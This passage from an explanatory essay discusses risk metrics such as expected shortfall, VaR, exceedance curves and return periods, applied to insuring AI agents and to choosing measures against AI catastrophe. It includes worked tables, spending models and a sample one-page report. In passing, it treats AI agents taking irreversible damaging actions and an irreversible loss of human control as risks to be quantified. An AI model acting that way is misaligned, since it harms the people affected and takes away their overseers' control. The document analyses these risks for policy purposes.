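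Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use ES to price insurance for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code or moving money. Their premium for each task is the expected claim plus a margin, plus a charge proportional to the 95% ES. In their simulations, premiums without this charge covered claims and administrative costs only 4.5% of the time. With the charge at its highest setting, premiums covered them 79.8% of the time, but fewer customers bought cover. The loss sizes come from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers do not yet have claim records for AI agents.

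The ES of single tasks does not capture a failure that many customers share. Let q be the annual chance of one, S the average loss per customer in a year when it happens, and I the average in other years. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

With q = 1%, S = $50,000 and I = $1,000, the expected loss is $1,490 per customer. For a very large insurer, the average loss is almost exactly $1,000 in 99 years out of 100 and $50,000 in the other. Its standard deviation stays near $4,900 however many policies the insurer sells. The 95% VaR is $1,000 and the 95% ES is $10,800. Xu and colleagues conclude that accurate prices for single tasks are not enough, and that shared failures also require limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop.

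*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a simple formula for q. If AI agents cause an average of n incidents a year, and each has a chance s of disrupting a service that all the customers use, then q = 1 − e^(−ns). Twenty incidents a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing such a disruption, give a q of about 1%. An insurer might be able to count incidents, but it has almost no basis for estimating s.

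No insurer appears to have published a probable maximum loss (PML) or an exceedance curve for AI losses by early December 2026, although some may calculate them privately. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that the methods are ready but that no loss history exists to calibrate them. It recommends using cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates as substitutes. Cloud outages are a natural place to start because cyber catastrophe models already include them. They are an imperfect substitute, however, because customers notice an outage at once, whereas a model that gives slightly wrong advice could cause losses for months before anyone finds the fault. Direct evidence would take decades to gather, as it would for any insurer's 200-year loss.

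*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk of accumulated losses as low at present or manageable through exclusions, because most uses of AI are narrow and the insurance market is young. It predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. Exclusions protect insurers by leaving these losses with their customers.

Policy limits also weaken the objection that losses have no maximum. An insurer with 400 AI policies, each limited to $25 million, can lose at most $10 billion on claims within those limits, even if every customer uses the same model. It could publish that figure without estimating any probability. Similarly, *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, recommends reporting a stressed loss separately from the expected loss. The stressed loss is the loss in a stated severe scenario, such as the failure of a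 shared component.

Policy limits make an insurer's curve less useful to the public, because the curve stops at the most the insurer would pay. If an AI company has $50 million of liability cover and causes $500 billion of damage, the insurer loses $50 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether such a catastrophe could bankrupt the company and leave most of the damages unpaid. Estimating that risk would require a curve of the total damage, which an insurer does not need for setting its own capital.

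## Applying the conventions to AI catastrophe and to measures that reduce it

A government choosing between AI safety measures may pick a different one depending on which figure it uses to compare them. Nobody appears to have published a curve of total AI losses on which to test this, so this section uses the 10,000 simulated years from the opening example instead.

### Two measures and one target

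Suppose two measures cost the same. Measure A prevents five of the ten $10,000 million losses. Measure B prevents 60 of the 90 losses of $100 million. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| 99.5% VaR | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 99.5% ES | 2,080 | 1,090 | 2,062 |
| Chance of a loss above $10 million | 1% | 0.95% | 0.4% |
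| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

With B, losses exceed $10 million in 40 years out of 10,000, fewer than the 50 years beyond a 99.5% VaR, so VaR falls to $10 million. With A, losses still exceed $10 million in 95 years, and VaR doesn't change. A saves $5 million a year on average and B saves $0.6 million, but an agency that had to lower its 99.5% VaR would buy B, even if it cost several times as much as A.

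The result is different at other levels. Neither A nor B changes the 99% VaR. At 99.95%, A cuts VaR from $10,000 million to $100 million and B has no effect. The choice of level therefore determines which measure looks better.

A measure can help meet a VaR target even though it increases the risk. Suppose measure C prevents the same 60 losses as B, but its own failures add two more years with a $10,000 million loss. VaR still falls to $10 million, while the mean rises to $13.2 million and ES to $2,462 million. In one of Perrier's simulations, AI also lowered VaR but raised ES.

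Investors have a similar incentive. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled an investor who must keep the probability of ending below a set level of wealth under a limit, such as 1%. The investor's best plan is to insure fully against moderate losses and leave the worst 1% of outcomes uninsured, because those are the most expensive to insure. In those outcomes, the investor loses more than one who faced no limit. A rule that instead limits the expected size of losses makes large losses smaller than they would be without a rule. This is a theoretical result about financial markets, but the same incentive exists wherever a rule limits the probability of bad outcomes but not their size.

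*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a simulation of AI agents in which the 99% VaR is about $17,000 and the 99% ES about $166,000. The ES is much higher because a few of the agents' actions do great damage and nobody can reverse them. The example also shows why a limit should apply to a period as well as to a single use. If the agents run a million sessions a year, a limit of one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions allows 1,000 such events a year. The simulated agents would cause about 660 and still meet the limit.

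### When the worst outcome has a ceiling

ES correctly ranks A above B, but it has its own limitation when losses have a maximum, as deaths do. Suppose a model contains only two outcomes, no deaths or the death of all 8 billion people.

| Chance of extinction | Mean deaths | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 million | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 1.1% | 88 million | 8 billion | 8 billion |
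| 0.5% | 40 million | 0 | 4 billion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0 | 0.8 billion |

A programme that cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.1% would remove almost half the risk without changing VaR or ES. VaR drops to zero when the chance reaches 1% and remains zero at lower chances, so it is zero even when the chance of extinction is 0.1%. ES begins to fall only when the chance is below 1%.

The curve changes at every step, because its height just below 8 billion deaths is the chance of extinction. The buffered probability of exceedance, a less common figure, also keeps changing. It reverses the ES calculation, in that the analyst fixes an average loss and finds what share of all outcomes, counted from the worst, has that average. For an average of 4 billion deaths, the share is 4% when the chance of extinction is 2%, and 2.2% when the chance is 1.1%.

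If extinction is the only disaster in the model, however, a curve adds nothing to a single probability. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, when the loss from an event is fixed, the expected loss is the event's probability multiplied by a constant. A researcher who cares only about extinction can therefore publish one probability, as long as they also state the period it covers, how they define extinction and what assumptions they made. A curve becomes useful when the model also includes disasters that kill a million or a hundred million people.

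Counting deaths also makes losing 99% of humanity look almost the same as losing everyone. The difference is enormous for people who value future generations, so extinction needs its own line in any table of deaths.

### Risks that change from year to year

A return period describes a growing risk poorly. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster above some size is 0.1% next year and doubles every year. The return period is 1,000 years based on next year's chance, but about 63 years based on the fifth year's. The chance of at least one such disaster in the five years is about 3.1%, about six times what it would be if the annual chance stayed at 0.1%.

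Engineers who design dikes face the same problem because the climate is changing. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, propose stating which years a structure will be in use and the chance that it will fail during that period. In their example, where floods slowly get worse, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the highest water level from 2015 to 2064 will exceed 11.5 metres. An engineer who assumed that the climate of 2015 would last would build the dike to 10.9 metres. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, so a return period based on that wait would depend heavily on what happens after the dike is out of use.

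Rootzén and Katz add a chart of the risk in each year and a variant of their measure that limits the risk in the worst single year, both of which would suit AI. Carpenter and colleagues' loss model assumes that events occur at a constant rate, but a modeller could let the rate vary, add it up over the period and use the total in the same formula for the chance of at least one event.

With AI, the risk could change within months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI system that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The model defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and takes its inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%.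 The group has also proposed limiting the existential risk from each leading company to 1% a month. Even a constant 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year. Without protection, the final system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times over the limit.

Gan distinguishes the danger of using a powerful system, which grows with time, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the danger of the advances over more years but does not reduce it. Suppose a series of advances carries a 20% total chance of catastrophe. If companies make these advances over four years instead of one, the average annual chance falls from 20% to 5.4%, but the total is still 20%. A report that gave only annual figures would make the slower path look much safer, even if nobody used the extra time for safety research.

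### Deaths, money and loss of control

An exceedance curve needs a single unit, but AI could cause harms that have no common unit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, used one five-step scale for ten kinds of harm. The top step, "catastrophic", begins at 1 million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies often value a life at about $10 million in safety decisions. At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

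Mean scores on this scale can also hide large differences in expected loss, because each step covers financial losses roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. A risk certain to cause a step 3 loss, which is at most $100 million, has a mean score of 3. A risk with a 50% chance of step 1 and a 50% chance of step 5 has the same mean score, but its expected loss is at least $50 billion. In the study's results, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both have a mean score of 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competition a 16.6% chance.

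The experts assigned a probability to every step, so their answers give an exceedance curve for each risk. But the top step for deaths runs from 1 million to extinction, an 8,000-fold range, and the curve has no detail within that range.

A modeller can avoid putting deaths, financial losses and loss of control on a common scale by recording each separately in every simulated run. The modeller can then report an exceedance curve for deaths, another for financial losses, and a definition and probability for loss of control. Readers who want a total can apply their own conversion rate. Because each run records all three harms, the modeller can also count how often a disaster exceeds a limit on either deaths or financial losses.

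### Showing the benefit of a measure

Most measures against rare disasters make no difference in most years. Measure A changes the outcome in five years out of 10,000, so the median and the 99.9% quantile of its benefit are both zero. Measure B changes the outcome in 60 years out of 10,000, and the 99.5% quantile of its benefit is $100 million. A chart of benefits by percentile would make B look better, even though A is more valuable.

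Drawing the curves with and without the measure on the same axes is clearer. The area between them is the average annual benefit, which is $5 million for A and $0.6 million for B. The gap at each loss level shows how much that level contributes to the benefit. Nearly all of A's benefit lies between the $100 million and $10,000 million loss levels.

The modeller should run both versions on the same simulated years. With two independent sets of 10,000 years, the difference between the means for B has a standard error of about $4.5 million, so B could easily appear to do harm. With the same years, it is less than $0.1 million, because the years that B does not affect cancel out.

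Both curves also need a clear baseline. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates with and without "pragmatic mitigations". With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. But the study did not specify the mitigations, so experts may have imagined different policies, and nobody can tell which policy would bring the benefit. *R-BED* recommends measuring losses against a stated alternative and notes that the difference can be negative. The curves should show negative differences too, as measure C's would.

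### Disagreement between experts

People who disagree about the worst outcomes may choose different measures. If the annual chance of the $10,000 million loss is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, A saves only $0.5 million a year by halving that chance, which is less than B saves. At the same cost, A is better if the chance is above 0.012%. Experts with very different estimates could still agree that the chance is above 0.012%, and a separate curve for each expert would show whether they do.

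Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves was designed for this, but it requires a simulation of actual losses, which SaferAI's cyber models lack. A chart of expert estimates can look deceptively similar. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an essay from a project on modelling AI risk, uses estimates from reviewers of an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The median estimate implies a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe. In the essay's exceedance plot, about 10% of experts put the chance above 17% and about 5% put it above 27%. The horizontal axis shows estimated probabilities, not losses, so the plot shows how much experts disagree and doesn't cover smaller disasters.

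An earlier essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that "means are misleading" for such estimates. It used a survey of 42 people about the six steps in Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Treating the answers as a range of possible values instead gave a best estimate of 1.6%, and a better than even chance that the true risk was below 3%.

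The essay is right that an average can hide two different situations. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 35%, the average of 18% describes neither, and research to find out which is true could be very valuable. But anyone who has to decide before then should still use 18% as the chance of catastrophe. A figure chosen because it is typical would be too low, just as the median is too low when a few possible losses are much larger than the rest.

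### Is the mean enough?

Someone who wants to minimise expected harm, and has a reliable estimate of it, does not need the rest of the curve. A saves more than B on average, so A is the better purchase at the same price. Much practical advice also relies on expected loss alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a rule that Gordon and Loeb derived for information security in 2002, under which a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on preventing it. For the insurer, the limit would be $4.3 million a year. The rule depends on assumptions about how spending reduces risk. At $4.5 million a year, A would exceed the limit but save $5 million on average, so even someone who cared only about the mean should buy it.

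One reply is that people are averse to risk and would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin. Decision-makers can still use a mean if they give large losses extra weight, as Evans and Verlander proposed for accidents. But people disagree about the weights, and they need the exceedance curve to apply their own.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how much these weights can matter. They consider a planner deciding whether to develop AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would often refuse if the chance of extinction could not be eliminated. But if people's wellbeing can grow without limit as they get richer, the expected gains can outweigh the danger. Two governments that accept the same probabilities could therefore reach opposite decisions.

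Very different risks can have the same mean, so a mean also does not show whether a company meets a limit on the chance of disaster. Transparency is perhaps the best reason to publish more than the mean. Suppose two programmes each save 1,000 lives on average. One almost certainly prevents 1,000 ordinary deaths, while the other lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 million, which nobody can check. A reader who sees only the averages cannot tell which kind of claim to examine.

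These replies support publishing the curve but not choosing measures by VaR. An expected-value maximiser can calculate the mean from a published curve, because the mean is the area under it. The same person would have bought B if they had used a VaR target.

### Models of spending on AI safety

Jones asks how much of GDP a country should spend each year to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. People in the model care only about their own lives, and the risk arrives once, after ten years. In the baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% without spending, and half of that is beyond the reach of any spending. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best level of spending depends strongly on the initial risk:

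| Chance of extinction without spending | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Chance after spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

A family of curves would help here because experts disagree about the risk by more than the range in this table. A single VaR figure would not help, because in the baseline the 99.5% VaR is the whole population both before and after the spending. A government with a VaR target would therefore see no benefit from spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years.

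Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero. That 33.1% reflects uncertainty about the parameters, not the chance that the money is wasted. In the baseline, spending lowers the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, so more than 99% of the time it does not affect whether people survive.

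Each simulation also assumes that the government knows the parameters, but a real government has to choose one amount without knowing them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the baseline values are right and a 50% chance that spending has no effect. The best amount is 15.8% in the first case and zero in the second, which average 7.9%. The best single choice in Jones's model is 8.3%, which is close to that average, but the gap could be larger under other assumptions. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

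A curve would also include disasters short of extinction, which the model leaves out. A programme against AI-designed viruses would probably prevent some outbreaks that kill millions. Including these outbreaks would hardly change the mean, since a 5% chance of 10 million deaths adds only 500,000 expected deaths to the 80 million from a 1% chance of extinction. But a health ministry would want to know about a disaster that is five times as likely as extinction and that it might be able to contain.

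Gan's model also has only one kind of disaster. One policy in the model starts with safety research, then develops AI at the usual pace and uses spare computing power for more safety research. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers in separate units. Gan calculates the 8% using the lowest research productivity at which this policy can meet both the monthly risk limit and a deadline on delay. If research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, another version of the policy reduces customers' loss to 4.1%. A curve for each level of productivity would show how much of the benefit depends on this unknown.

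### A one-page report

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a report card for AI systems that combines estimates of likelihood and severity, in bands about a factor of ten wide, with a record of the assumptions behind them. An exceedance curve could use the same bands. *R-BED* usefully restricts VaR and ES to cases where the loss distribution is defensible, and calls for stress scenarios otherwise.

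The sample below follows both suggestions, using invented figures for a rule that would require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Three groups of experts estimate the chance of each death toll, and the averages give the groups equal weight. The rule halves the chance of 100 million or more deaths but leaves the 99% VaR unchanged. It cuts the mean by only 6% because it does not change the chance of extinction. For simplicity, the summary figures use the lower end of each band of deaths.

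Deaths in the worst AI incident, 2027 to 2031:

| Deaths | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Average with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 1% | 3% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| 1 million or more | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 100 million or more | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Everyone | 0.001% | 0.009% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Other entries on the page:

| Entry | Sample content |
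|---|---|
| Baseline | Laws and company safeguards in force on December 1, 2026 |
| Mean deaths | 1.79 million without the rule, 1.69 million with it; extinction accounts for 1.6 million of each |
| 99% VaR and ES | VaR: 10,000 deaths with or without the rule. ES: 179 million without it, 169 million with it. Omit both if the experts cannot defend the curve |
| Chance that the first incident with 1 million or more deaths falls in each year | 0.07%, 0.11%, 0.18%, 0.27%, 0.37% |
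| Financial loss of $100 billion or more | 6% without the rule, 5% with it |
| Irreversible loss of human control | 0.1%, 1% and 5% from the three groups; no estimate of the rule's effect |
| Stress scenario, without a probability | An engineered virus spreads in ten cities for a month before doctors identify it |
| Left out | Types of attack that no expert described; incidents that trigger one another |
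| Checked against data | Yearly attempts to order dangerous DNA; share of test orders that screening catches |
| Not checked | Every probability for 1 million or more deaths |
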